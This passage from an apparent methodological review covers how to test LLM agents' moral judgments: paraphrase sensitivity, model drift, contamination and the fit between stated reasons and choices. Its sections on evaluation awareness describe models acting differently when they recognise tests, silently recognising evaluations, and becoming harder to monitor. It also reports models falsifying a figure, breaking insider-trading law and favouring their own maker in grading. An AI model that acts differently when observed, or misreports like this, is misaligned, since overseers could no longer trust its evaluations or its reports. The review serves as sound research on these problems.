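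The models could also have scored low in Hindi because they understand it poorly, and the annotators may have agreed less with one another, so the scores don't show that the models apply foreign norms. Before comparing languages, a researcher should ask the agents factual questions about the dilemma in each language. If an agent can't say how many people are in the camp, its vote against the camp doesn't express a norm.

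### Telling noise from proper sensitivity

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* that a method that gives every option the same score is robust but meaningless. A good judge changes the verdict when the morally relevant facts change. People also respond to the wording and order of questions, so a fair test compares a model's answers with human answers to the same versions, not with those of an ideal respondent.

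To tell the two kinds of change apart, the researcher can edit one relevant fact, predict the direction of the effect, and then run the edit in every cell of the grid. If the hamlet releases the committee from its promise and the camp's share rises in all eight cells, chance is an unlikely explanation, because eight shifts in the same direction would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. In that case, the agents respond to the promise even though they also lean towards "yes". If the share rises in four cells and falls in four, the apparent effect is noise. A control edit of similar length, such as a change in the truck's colour, shows how much any edit moves the votes.

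A paraphrase control can change how we read a headline figure. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that retelling a case from a different angle, with the same facts, reversed 28.6% of decisions on average, but plain paraphrases of the same cases reversed about 18%. Descriptions that emphasised particular values had a clear effect beyond that of paraphrasing in the three small models tested. More vivid descriptions reversed no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

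Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, turned the distinction into a scoring system. Nine models acted as agents in three situations, such as a chemical leak in which an engineer asks for immediate intervention but the rules require a manager's approval. The researchers crossed five paraphrases with five levels of severity and ran each combination 100 times. They scored four properties:

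- *Stability* is high if paraphrases at the same severity produce the same rate of action.
- *Monotonicity* is high if rising severity moves the rate in one direction. It is the net change divided by the total movement, with a correction for chance. Rates of 20%, 40%, 35%, 60% and 80% give 60/70, or 0.86 before the correction.
- *Decisiveness* is high if the rates are far from 50%.
- *Pareto viability* is high if the agent chooses correctly once everyone affected, and everyone in authority, wants the same thing. It equals 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of correct choices.

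An agent that never changes its answer fails on the last property. Half of these clear cases call for action and half for restraint, so an agent that always acts gets *c* = 0.5 and scores zero on it. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four property scores, so it is also zero.

Paraphrasing alone changed how often models acted by up to 99 percentage points (in Claude Sonnet 4.6), and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Yet monotonicity was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation, so the average over paraphrases usually moved in a consistent direction as severity rose. The models were responding to both the stakes and the wording. Temperature also mattered in a separate test on insider trading, where DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5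 did not break it at any setting.

Libert and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system's values are the right ones if its verdicts depend on phrasing, because such a system does not follow any policy consistently. This is a good reason not to attribute a principle to an agent from one prompt. They also conclude that alignment cannot apply to current LLM agents, which is a stronger claim than three deliberately balanced dilemmas can support. The 99-point shift is the largest among many comparisons, and some models scored close to 1 on the chemical leak.

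Coherence also depends partly on content. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant before testing whether an agent responds to them, and moral theories disagree about which facts those are. The question arises in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, where Sauter and Schirmer (2026) edited dilemmas in three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the suffering more vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Prompt noise is an unlikely explanation, because they averaged over three question formats and both answer orders.

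Only the change to a relative altered the facts. The other two edits emphasised what was already at stake, so the shifts they produced could be a systematic framing effect rather than a response to a moral reason. A strict impartialist would say that the relative shouldn't matter either. In a survey of 132 people, all three edits had an effect, but people responded most to the relative (12 points), while most of the models responded most to the benefits. So a model that matches people's verdicts on the unedited dilemmas may still respond differently from people when the dilemmas are edited.

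### Steady averages and unsteady rankings

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against this instability. The researchers gave ten models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, with each option expressing one of ten values. Across five versions of the prompt, the share of choices going to each value varied by 2.5% of its average, compared with 9.3% for scores on a standard values questionnaire. The ten models also had almost identical value profiles, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00.

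Concrete decisions may well be steadier than self-descriptions, but a share taken over thousands of questions can stay the same while many individual answers change. If 700 of 1,000 decisions favour the camp and a new wording flips 150 in each direction, the share is still 70%, although 30% of the decisions have changed. The questionnaire has only 40 items, so fewer of its changes cancel out. The result supports claims about a model's average over many dilemmas, but a deliberation study usually has only one or a handful.

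Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a consistent ranking lies behind such averages. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for every pairing of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. The choices form a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that a model that judges harm worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disloyalty must also judge harm worse than disloyalty. Each model judged 12 sets of examples, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders.

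The majority choices formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Only eight of those rankings, six of them from GPT-5.2, were decisive, with a probability of at least 90% for every pair. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models produced a ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad.

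Wasson and colleagues call this stable hierarchy an artifact of averaging, because in some models it matches none of the individual sets. This is a fair warning against using the average to describe how a model decides any one case. But 36 of 60 is also far from what random choices would produce. Seven items make 21 pairs, and random choices would form a ranking with probability 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%. A single reversed pair can break a ranking.

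Averaging over both orders is also the usual way to remove a preference for the first option, so the average may reveal a weak tendency that position effects hide in each set. Testing whether the averaged ranking predicts a model's choices between new examples would show whether this is so. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and letting them reason might change the result.

### When the model changes

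Many of the findings in this field come from models that have since been replaced. Some have had a later test:

| Finding | Original models | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models are more utilitarian | o1-mini, compared with GPT-4o | Himmelreich: holds in part for o3 and o3-mini, both from 2025 |
| Models lean towards "no" | Models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families, in Cheung and colleagues | Huang: biases persist in newer models, but differ in kind and direction |
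| Models prefer inaction | The same | Lee and colleagues: persists in most newer models tested, usually at lower rates |
| Groups accept more direct harm | Six models, including GPT-4.1 | Still rests on the original six |
| Speaking order changes verdicts | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Wang and Koch tested peer pressure on GPT-5.4, but not speaking order |

The two findings about groups matter most for deliberation studies but have the least support from current models. The cross-language study has more support because its current version includes Qwen and Gemma models from 2026.

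A model's answers can change even when its name stays the same. Himmelreich gave the original trolley prompt to the same dated version of GPT-4o in two runs nine days apart, with 1,000 and 100 answers, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. OpenAI may have changed the safety filters or other software around the model. When Huang repeated identical prompts to GPT-5.6-Luna three to fourteen days later, about 14% of its answers changed, but its average position hardly moved.

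To make a rerun possible, a researcher should save the full prompts and transcripts and record the following:

- the exact version of each model and the date and time of every call;
- the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the software configuration, which Himmelreich regrets not having saved;
- the temperature, and both the amount of reasoning requested and the amount used, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a low setting did no reasoning in 96.5% of Huang's calls;
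- the route of access, because command-line programs can add hidden instructions to a prompt even at their minimum settings;
- the code for turn-taking, memory and voting, with any random seeds.

Researchers can check whether a model changed during the study by sending it the same small set of prompts at the start and end of data collection. If they also include at least one open model and keep a copy of its weights, others can still run that model after the commercial ones are withdrawn.

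## Checking whether the agents recognise the test

A finding can hold in every cell of a grid because the agents recognise the same experiment or test in all the wordings. They may know the experiment and its published result from their training data, which is a form of contamination. They may also notice that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and answer accordingly.

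An agent may recognise the experiment itself or only notice that it is being tested, and either can produce a result that looks like a value. Suppose a group behind a veil of ignorance chooses the floor constraint. An agent may choose it because it has read that students in the experiment did. An agent that has never come across the experiment may still notice the tidy list of options, infer that a researcher is measuring its fairness, and pick whatever looks fair. In both cases the choice would be steady and the reasons would sound sincere, but the result would not show how the agent would divide a real budget. The two problems also need different remedies. A newly invented story stops the agent from relying on a memorised result, but it can look just as much like a test. A realistic setting may hide the test, but it won't disguise a famous dilemma.

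### Naming the experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran 41,904 trials of seven classic psychology experiments on LLM agents. Each experiment had a textbook version and a new version with the same structure but invented content, such as strings of symbols to match instead of lines. Some prompts named the experiment and others presented it as a routine task. Two of the seven did not transfer to LLMs in a usable form. The other five test these effects:

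- Conformity: people who hear others agree on an obviously wrong answer often give it too.
- Framing: people prefer a sure outcome to a gamble more often when the prompt describes gains than when it describes losses.
- Anchoring: an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it.
- Sunk cost: people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it.
- Minimal groups: people give more points to members of their own group, even if a coin flip created the groups.

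The table shows the results for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B without a persona. The last row gives refusals instead of the effect itself.

| Measure | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | New, unnamed | New, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (wrong answers) | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing (gap in sure choices, points) | 50 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 |
| Anchoring (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
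| Sunk cost (gap in continuing, points) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal groups (refusals) | – | 14% | 24% | 19% | 10% |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. When GPT-OSS conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's wrong one. A researcher who had run only the named version would have reported that the model conforms more than people do. The name may have reminded the model of a published result, or the words "conformity experiment" may have acted as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests distinguishing these explanations by giving a conformity task the wrong name, such as "anchoring study", but has not yet done so.

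The framing effect was larger on invented scenarios, so the model was not just repeating the textbook figure. It may still have reproduced the result expected of a framing experiment, even in an unfamiliar story. Each version used a single scenario, so the difference in effect size is only suggestive.

Naming the experiment hardly affected anchoring. The arbitrary number had no effect on GPT-OSS's answers to questions it could already answer, but when the quantity was invented, its answers almost exactly matched the number. As Bose points out, using the number may be sensible in that case, because no other information was available. The sunk-cost effect did not appear under any condition.

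Naming the experiment also made no difference to two Llama models without a persona, which conformed in less than 1% of trials. But when the prompt combined the name with an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of textbook trials and 4% of new ones. Recall of the specific experiment would produce such a drop, although the models also differed in how well they did the new task alone.

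### One-sentence personas and refusals

The agreeable persona was a single sentence describing someone warm and cooperative who values group harmony. The disagreeable one described someone sceptical who is comfortable disagreeing. The disagreeable sentence eliminated conformity in all three models. In GPT-OSS it also reversed the framing effect in the named textbook version, from 62 points to −32. In one of the two experiments that did not transfer, about returning favours, the agreeable agent granted every costly request and the disagreeable agent granted almost none, whether or not they had received a favour, so the experiment could not measure the effect of receiving one. Bose treats all these effects as responses to an instruction rather than as evidence of personality, because the sentences explicitly mention disagreement and group harmony.

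In the minimal-group experiment, GPT-OSS refused to divide the points in 24% of trials of the named textbook version, but in only about 2% with either persona. Naming the study raised refusals for the textbook groups but lowered them for the fictional ones, perhaps because the name made clear that the exercise was harmless. Bose's program at first recorded the refusals as unreadable answers, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had typed curly ones.

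Dropping refusals can bias a comparison between conditions. Suppose 24 of 100 relief committees refuse to vote and 46 of the remaining 76 choose the camp. The share among those that voted is 61%, but if all 100 had voted, it could have been anywhere from 46% to 70%. If only two committees refuse in another condition, a difference between the conditions may reflect which committees voted. Researchers should therefore report refusals as an outcome and give this range alongside the share among those that voted.

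### Veils and trolleys

The models' training data very likely included text about the veil of ignorance. A model that repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's result would choose the floor constraint, and one that repeated Rawls would maximize the floor. These were the two most common choices among Deck and colleagues' agents. The difference between the Gemini groups and the Chinese-model groups could therefore come from which text the models recalled, and the published counts cannot rule this out.

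Bose's design would fit their experiment well. The researcher could name the 1992 study in half the sessions and replace income with, say, shares of irrigation water among farms. A further test of memory would be to change the trade-off so that a tiny gain for the worst-off farm requires large losses for the others. Agents that weigh the options should then support a floor less often, while agents that repeat a known result should support it about as often as before.

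The trolley problem is harder to disguise. The original prompt in Himmelreich's replication named it without describing it, so the models could answer only from what they had learned. Moving the scene to a chemical plant removes the trolley, but the choice between five lives and one is just as famous, so the numbers and the relationships would have to change as well. Even the relief committee's conflict between a promise and a greater need is a standard example in ethics teaching, so models may recognise the problem even when the story is invented.

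### Telling the model that it is in a test

The clearest evidence that awareness can change a morally loaded answer comes from an estimation task. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that he had a bet with a friend, and that they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Half the prompts swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side half the time.

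Let *p* be the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both directions. The bias is

*b* = 2(*p* − 0.5).

This score also estimates the share of answers that the bet influenced. If a share *b* of answers always favours the good cause and the rest split evenly, then *p* = *b* + (1 − *b*)/2, which gives the same formula. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning that about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, meaning that 58% of its estimates did.

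The team then reran the task on some of the models with an opening line saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation testing the model's behaviour. The bias fell in almost all of them. In Claude Opus 4.7 it nearly vanished, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro it became negative.

Betley and colleagues conclude that hidden awareness of the test probably did not cause the original bias, because telling a model what it already knew should have changed nothing. The argument is reasonable but not decisive. A vague suspicion may affect a model less than an explicit statement, and the line may have worked as a warning to be careful. Gemini's negative score also needs explaining, because a model that simply ignored the bet would score zero.

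The result means that a model in a study of values may favour good causes less when it knows that someone is watching. But the bias is not purely moral, because it was as high or nearly as high when the only consequence was that the user and his friend would have to run 200 metres naked. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may care little about the outcome or may not let what it cares about affect its estimates.

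Other answers hardly change when the researcher tells the models they are being tested. In *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe*, Flynn (2026) gave models scenes from his own science fiction novels, including one about a robot child whose family cannot afford to repair her hand. He scored the depth of their moral reasoning from 0 to 3 on four dimensions. He then told four open models that he was evaluating their moral depth and asked the questions again. None of the 16 scores changed, though the answers became longer and some began by promising to demonstrate moral depth.

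This is useful evidence that knowing about a test does not automatically improve a model's moral reasoning, but the scale may be too coarse to detect small changes. Flynn notes that one model's answer to a key question became less sophisticated, yet its score stayed the same. The study is small, Claude did most of the scoring, and the scores measure how well a model reasons, not which norm it chooses.

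### Guessing what the test is for

The direction of the effect may depend on what the agent believes the researcher wants. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use.

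The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one will think it should ignore it. The guesses were not assigned at random, so the cases that led to the wrong guess may also have been harder. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately.

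The same could happen in a moral discussion. An agent that thinks the relief committee scenario tests honesty has a reason to choose the hamlet, and one that thinks it tests compassion has a reason to choose the camp. They would disagree because they had guessed differently about what the researcher was testing, and a reader could mistake this for a difference in values.

### Recognition that never reaches the transcript

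Searching the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" gives only a lower bound on how often the agents recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Without prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified the evaluation in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%.

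To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to discuss evaluation in its reasoning. The model used the sign in answering 99.7% of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, 14.8% of messages from ordinary users, and only 5.0% of harmful requests written to test safety. It seems to have responded more to the exam format than to the purpose of the request. Agents may therefore recognise a study as a test if it asks them to choose from four principles or rate an act from 1 to 7.

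The team then used three kinds of tool to try to predict the sign from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of each reached median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts. On one set, none did clearly better than guessing. The sign is an artificial stand-in for recognition in a single model, but the result suggests that researchers cannot yet rely on such tools to identify agents that have recognised a test.

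Silent recognition may become harder to catch as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them. A model can also notice a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the company says little about which way those choices moved, or how far, which is information that a study of values needs.

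### What a researcher can check

The simplest check is to ask each agent afterwards what it thinks the study was about. An open question is best, because "Did you realise this was a test?" suggests the answer. The researcher can then compare the votes of agents that guessed different purposes. But even an open question may make an agent suspect a test when it hadn't during the vote, and an agent may infer the purpose from its own verdict. Asking the same question after ordinary conversations shows how often agents report a study where there was none. In a group, one suspicious agent can also alert the rest. If each of five agents has an independent 20% chance of mentioning a test, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of discussions. None of the experiments in this section let agents talk freely with one another, so they can't show how much such a remark changes a group's decision.

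To test whether agents are recalling a particular text, researchers can write new cases with the same structure. They should write several, because a single new case may differ from the original in difficulty as well as familiarity. If a result disappears on all of them, it probably depended on recall, but a result that persists may still come from knowledge of how such experiments usually turn out, as the framing effect shows.

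Comparing declared and undeclared versions measures the effect of the declaration, but the undeclared group may not be unaware. Suppose a share *a* of its agents already suspect a test, and suspicion raises the camp's share of the vote by *δ*. If declaring the test has the same effect as suspecting it, the two versions differ by only

(1 − *a*)*δ*.

With *a* at 95% and *δ* at 40 points, the visible difference is 2 points, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 10,000 runs of each version. If a model nearly always suspects a test, finding no difference is therefore weak evidence. Researchers can learn more by varying the stated purpose, calling the same session a test of honesty, compassion or reading comprehension. If the votes change with the label, the agents are responding to what they think the researcher wants. If the votes do not change, the agents may still have ignored the label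 and relied on their own guess about the purpose.

The researcher can also embed the choice in ordinary work. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets. Nobody had asked either agent which company it preferred. Similarly, the researcher could have a relief agent draw up tomorrow's driving schedule from a folder of emails, one containing the promise to the hamlet and another the camp's report.

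If the truck goes to the camp, the agent may have weighed the promise or overlooked it, so experimenters should ask it in a separate run to list the commitments in the emails. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

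## Checking the choices against the reasons given and later actions

An LLM agent can find the promise in its emails and argue well for breaking it without having reasoned its way to its vote. It has learned from an enormous amount of human argument, so it can supply the considerations that usually accompany a verdict even if they had no influence on it. People also invent reasons afterwards, but few can argue fluently about an unfamiliar case without having thought about it, so it is often safe to infer from a person's good arguments that they reasoned their way to a verdict. Readers of deliberation studies are especially likely to make the same inference about agents, because the transcripts consist almost entirely of reasons.

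### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. According to UAB, where co-author Joshua May is a philosopher, the paper argues that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well in wide use. A model that sends the truck to the right place for no good reason may send it to the wrong place when the situation changes.

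The paper identifies three challenges for anyone testing competence:

- **Imitation.** Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, explain what the *Nature* paper calls the "facsimile problem": nothing in a model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in it. To avoid contamination as well, Haas and colleagues want new cases, built to defeat a model's talent for guessing the expected answer.
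- **Many interacting considerations.** Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. It makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A test should vary both kinds of feature and check that only the relevant ones change the answer.
- **Pluralism.** Moral standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, which no clever test can fix. The paper suggests a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

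May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

### High-minded reasons

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted people's moral reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, applied his scale to 13 models. Each model answered six classic dilemmas under three prompts, and an LLM judge assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 answers.

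| Stage | Typical reason | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Rights and the social contract | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

The average stage of moral reasoning varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking the model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference either. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models learned in training how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development that normally leads to it.

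The uniform scores are weaker evidence of this than they appear. Arguments from rights about a theft and about a lie both count as stage 5, even if each deals closely with its own case. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of circularity, because the highest stages resemble the goals of the models' training, so models may score well for giving the kinds of answers developers reward. The result does show that a high stage score can't be used to tell a competent model from an imitator.

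Kasat and colleagues also found a fairly strong overall association between the models' reasons and their choices (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. The comparison has a conceptual problem because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices, and people can defend either side of his dilemmas at any stage.

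Researchers can test consistency directly, without the scale, by deleting the verdict from each agent's final statement and asking coders to predict the vote from the remaining reasons. If an agent writes that a promise binds whatever the consequences and then votes for the camp, the coders will predict wrongly. The share of wrong predictions, compared with the share for human statements, measures how often votes don't match the stated reasons.

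### Stated and revealed priorities

An agent's stated reasons may fit its vote without having produced it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the priorities that models state with those their decisions reveal. A model chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software rather than resolving a moral dilemma. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, and neither was better on all four. The model then named the attribute that had mattered most.

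From 400 such problems, Freedman and Toni estimated the weight of each attribute. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1, wrote *d*(*f*) for option A's lead over option B on attribute *f*, and fitted

log [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = *β*₀ + Σ *β*(*f*) · *d*(*f*).

Each product *β*(*f*) · *d*(*f*) is one attribute's contribution. The "revealed driver" is the attribute that contributes most to the choice the formula predicts.

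Suppose the relief agents' past votes give weights of 0.8 for need, 0.5 for the strength of a promise and 0.7 for road safety, with *β*₀ at zero. The camp leads the hamlet by one level on need, trails by two on the promise and leads by two on road safety. The contributions are 0.8, −1.0 and 1.4, which add up to 1.2, so the agents choose the camp with probability 77%. An agent that explains its vote by the camp's need has cited a factor that counted, though it contributed less than road safety (0.8 against 1.4).

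Freedman and Toni tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, so the choices were far from arbitrary. The attribute that the models named matched the one that their choices showed to be driving them 61.0% of the time.

That 61% alone is weak evidence about whether models know their own priorities. When the formula predicts the wrong option, a model that names a point in favour of its actual choice will almost never match. This caps the figure at about 80%, so the match among correctly predicted choices is about three quarters (61/80). But often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option, so a model can often match by naming one of them at random. If the levels were drawn evenly, such a model would match 59% of the time if it always chose the option with more advantages, and 77% if the number of advantages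 made no difference to its choice.

Freedman and Toni's interventions are better evidence. In three of the set-ups, they found 314 cases where the stated and revealed drivers differed. They then removed one attribute from the description, or set it to "medium" for both options, and asked again.

| Change to the prompt | Choice changed: revealed driver | Choice changed: stated driver |
|---|---|---|
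| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute made equal | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Some choices would have changed on a rerun with nothing altered, so the difference between the columns matters more than either column alone. When the two drivers disagreed, the record of past choices better predicted what would change the next choice.

The same method works on a moral discussion. If an agent says it chose the camp because 90 people are hungry there and only 20 in the hamlet, the researcher can put 50 people in each place, keep the rest of the ballot the same and rerun the vote, with an irrelevant edit as a control. If the camp wins as often as before, either the numbers did not decide the vote or another reason was sufficient without them. Changing both reasons together can show which explanation is right. The researcher should also vary facts that nobody cited, because a value can shape an answer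 that never mentions it, as the good causes did in Betley and colleagues' estimation task.

If the vote does change, the fact influenced it, but perhaps not as a moral reason. The agent might favour larger numbers in any question. Giving it a problem where a larger number counts against an option would help rule this out.

### From values to choices to actions

A model's general statements about its values are a poor guide to its choices. Huang and colleagues, whose ten models gave nearly identical advice on requests from Reddit, also had the models complete a standard values questionnaire. The questionnaire scores for the ten values correlated with the values expressed in the advice at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did both tasks. The "divergent action" in the paper's title refers to this gap between each model's questionnaire answers and its choices, not to differences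 between models.

The correlation of 0.32 is based on only ten values, and its 95% confidence interval, from about −0.39 to 0.79, is too wide to show that models are less consistent than people. The models understood the values. Four of them picked the option that best expressed a named value 88.7% of the time, and did only slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds that value.

The options may explain part of the gap. In one question, a parent complains that an ex-partner plans to introduce their son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The options include proposing a meeting about their agreement and reminding the ex-partner of the family's traditions. Someone who cares about tradition could still think the reminder is poor advice. The average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99, as one would expect if some options were better suggestions than others.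 All the "actions" were also multiple-choice answers about what somebody else should do.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse in a study of norms. In each prompt someone witnesses a crime, and the question is whether it is right to report it, whether people report it, or "Do you report it?" The researchers varied the type of crime, its severity and how close the witness is to the offender. This produced 1,296 prompts, and they ran each three times on six models.

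The models answered that reporting was right, and that they would do it, in more than 90% of cases on average, but they predicted that people would report in only about half. When o3-mini was asked about a burglary by the witness's best friend, it answered that reporting was right because personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act, but that loyalty would keep people from reporting. How close the witness was to the offender had a large effect on the predictions about people, but little effect on the models' answers about what was right or what they would do.

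Believing that people often fail to do what is right is coherent, though the paper calls this result an inconsistency. The paper also raises a fair concern that the norms models apply may discount loyalty, which many cultures treat as a duty and not just a temptation. The result means that an agent standing in for a person in a deliberation study will probably answer differently when asked what is right than when asked what that person would do.

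An answer to "Do you report it?" is still only a statement, since the model has no best friend and nobody receives a report. Reblitz-Richardson's model judged that a waiting time should be reported truthfully, then falsified it. Agents in Rehm's fishery voiced ethical concern about removing a member but voted for it anyway. The researcher therefore needs a later task in which the agent has to act. After the relief committee votes, the researcher could give each agent access to the dispatch system and a routine request to schedule the next day's journey. Some runs should leave the vote out of the agent's notes, because otherwise the agent may match the schedule to the vote only out of inertia.

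### Putting critical questions to an argument

Another way to test a reason is to attack it. Henselmans and colleagues built a procedure from the work of Douglas Walton, a philosopher who catalogued common types of argument and the questions that each must be able to answer. An argument from consequences, for instance, has to say how likely the consequences are and whether others count against it. The procedure has four steps:

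1. The model gives a verdict on a dilemma. The researchers collect the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument in each text and adapts its critical questions to the case.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score whether the answers are believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion, and whether the position stays stable.

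The nurse's argument that the hamlet would release the committee from its promise would face questions such as how she knows this and what happens if she is wrong. The procedure does not favour any particular verdict, so utilitarian and rule-based arguments can both score well.

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. Seven models failed on between 1.0% and 12.8% of their defences, while Llama 3.3 failed on 50.6% and Claude on 54.8%. Claude was judging its own defences, but GPT-5.4 failed them for insufficient support about as often as Claude did. Most weak defences hedged the original claim. Only 2.1% of all scores were for defences that contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

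Hedging sometimes improves an argument. If the nurse admits under questioning that she would need to call the hamlet first, her argument is better, but it may score lower on the rubric because it no longer supports her verdict. Henselmans and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend tests in which someone affected by the decision can accept or reject the concession.

They conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, in which an imitated argument collapses under questioning, is false for this set of dilemmas. That is right, but a good imitator could also withstand questioning. The training text contains both arguments and answers to the critical questions they provoke, and nothing in the procedure connects the model's answers to what produced its verdict. One possible control is to have the model defend the opposite verdict as well. If it defends both equally well, the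 score measures skill in debate.

In the eight models whose reasoning was available, at least in summary, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning on 20% to 42% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. A researcher who reads only what agents say to one another may therefore think them more concerned with consequences than their reasoning suggests. Part of the difference may be noise, since a single judge had to pick one label for each text, even when it mixed several types of argument.

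### When the relevant facts are buried

Most dilemmas are written with the irrelevant details left out, so some of the moral reasoning is done before anyone answers. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without that help. Their first experiment used 12 published stories. Six models and a group of ordinary people identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgement and said what else they would need to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

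The second experiment used 12 new stories that surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant facts. The other three models did about as well as people.

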